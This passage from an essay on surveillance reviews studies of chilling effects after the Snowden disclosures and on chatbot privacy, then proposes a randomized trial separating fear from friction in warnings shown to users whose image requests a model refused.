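Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. Penney reports that they found a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a comment on the paper, the statistician Lumley noted that the fall occurred in the United States but not in other countries, which is consistent with a reaction to American news. But searches that would only embarrass someone in front of a friend fell by a similar amount. Lumley wrote that either something else caused both falls or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. The second explanation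 is possible, and would mean that surveillance deters people from more than political reading. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker concluded that mass surveillance has a "meaningful chilling effect".

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on searches with Microsoft's Bing, web browsing and privacy tools. Interest in privacy rose briefly after Snowden's disclosures, then returned to its old level or below. The birth of Prince George in July 2013 had a far larger effect on searches than the disclosures did. American use of Tor grew by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks after the disclosures.

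The studies disagree partly because they measured different behaviour. Installing Tor takes effort, while not opening an article on dirty bombs takes none, so people could easily avoid such articles without installing Tor. Together, the studies make a modest chilling effect likely in the first months, but they don't establish how long it lasts.

Evidence on chatbots is thinner. No study seems to have compared what people typed before and after the Florida arrest or OpenAI's change of policy. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Most (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and respondents on average doubted the conversations would stay private. Yet 47% discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% discussed their finances.

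Interview studies have similar findings. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they disclosed more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. One exception is a participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) who feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". All of these studies recruited people who use chatbots, so they would miss anyone who already avoided chatbots out of fear.

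Many lawful users don't know about monitoring, so we can't conclude that they don't mind it. The same ignorance keeps misusers from being deterred and lawful users from holding back, and a campaign to make monitoring visible would change both. Tran and colleagues found that people judged the sharing of their chats mainly by whether they had consented and whether the data were anonymous, and a police referral is neither consensual nor anonymous.

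Monitoring could do the most harm to people who seek help. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive intervention, and the same fear could keep someone from telling a chatbot. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending people at risk of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. People who want to stop offending face a similar barrier. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list fear of legal repercussions among the reasons people who view CSAM don't seek treatment.

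On these numbers, it is better to warn only users whose requests the detector flags. On a service with 10 million users, a frightening notice to everyone would reach about 4.7 million people who discuss their health, if Tran's figure applies. If 1% of them stopped doing so, 47,000 people would lose a source of help, while the notice would deter at most 1,000 misusers. A warning shown only after a flagged request would reach about 10,000 lawful users, most of them while writing a crime novel or asking about the news rather than describing depression.

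### A trial that could separate fear from friction

A provider could run a trial to measure how much of a warning's effect comes from fear, starting with people whose requests for sexual images of real adults were just refused by its model. The trial should exclude CSAM and threats of violence, because nobody should delay the response to those for research. It should also exclude requests sent by scripts, since a script can't fear being caught.

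Everyone in the trial gets the refusal. Software then assigns each person at random to one of four groups.

| Group | Pause before the next request | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 15 seconds | Neutral text about the image tool |
| 3 | 15 seconds | The rules, and in many places the law, forbid such images |
| 4 | 15 seconds | The same in brief, plus: the company has recorded this request and can link it to the account |

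The three texts have the same length and layout and require the same click. The difference between groups 1 and 2 therefore measures the effect of friction, the difference between 2 and 3 measures the effect of learning or remembering the rule, and the difference between 3 and 4 measures the effect of a higher perceived risk of detection. Suppose that 40% of group 1 make another forbidden request within 90 days, compared with 35% of group 2, 32% of group 3 and 25% of group 4. Friction would then account for 5 percentage points of the reduction, the rule for 3 and fear of detection for 7.

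The separation wouldn't be perfect. People can infer from a refusal alone that software has noticed their request, so even group 1 may feel watched. The text in group 4 also has to be true, so it can't include false threats about the police.

Each person should see the same message every time, across all the accounts the provider can connect to them. Ahmia couldn't do this because it doesn't track individuals. Reviewers who don't know which message a person saw should judge that person's later requests, including reworded ones. Otherwise a message that only taught people to phrase their requests more carefully would look like a success.

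A provider that keeps detailed records for only a short time would need to decide in advance which ones to keep for longer, for how long, and who may see them. Umbach and colleagues had little data from before Google's new warning, because Google keeps such detailed records for only 90 days and the team agreed on its comparison countries two months after the launch.

The trial would also need to be much larger than the honeypot trials, whose largest group had 249 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 37%, it would need about 4,100 people in each group. A big AI provider could probably find that many within months, but no university could.

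Movement to other tools is the hardest outcome to measure because the provider can't see it. Surveys are unlikely to help, since none of the 99 intruders Vetterl invited to take one completed it. Several providers could let an independent research group match accounts across their services, but this would create a new form of surveillance and still miss models that people run on their own computers.

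A less intrusive method is to assign the texts by region in a second trial, then compare regional visits to deepfake sites and downloads of image models. However, the effect might be too diluted to detect. If people in the trial make up 1% of those sites' visitors, and a tenth of them respond to the warning by visiting twice as often, traffic rises by only 0.1%. The trial could therefore show fairly precisely whether fear keeps people from misusing one service, but only roughly whether it keeps them from misusing AI overall.

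The provider should also track the people whom the detector flagged by mistake. If those in group 4 use the service less for ordinary purposes than those in group 2, the provider will have measured a chilling effect on its customers and can weigh it against the misuse that the warning prevented.
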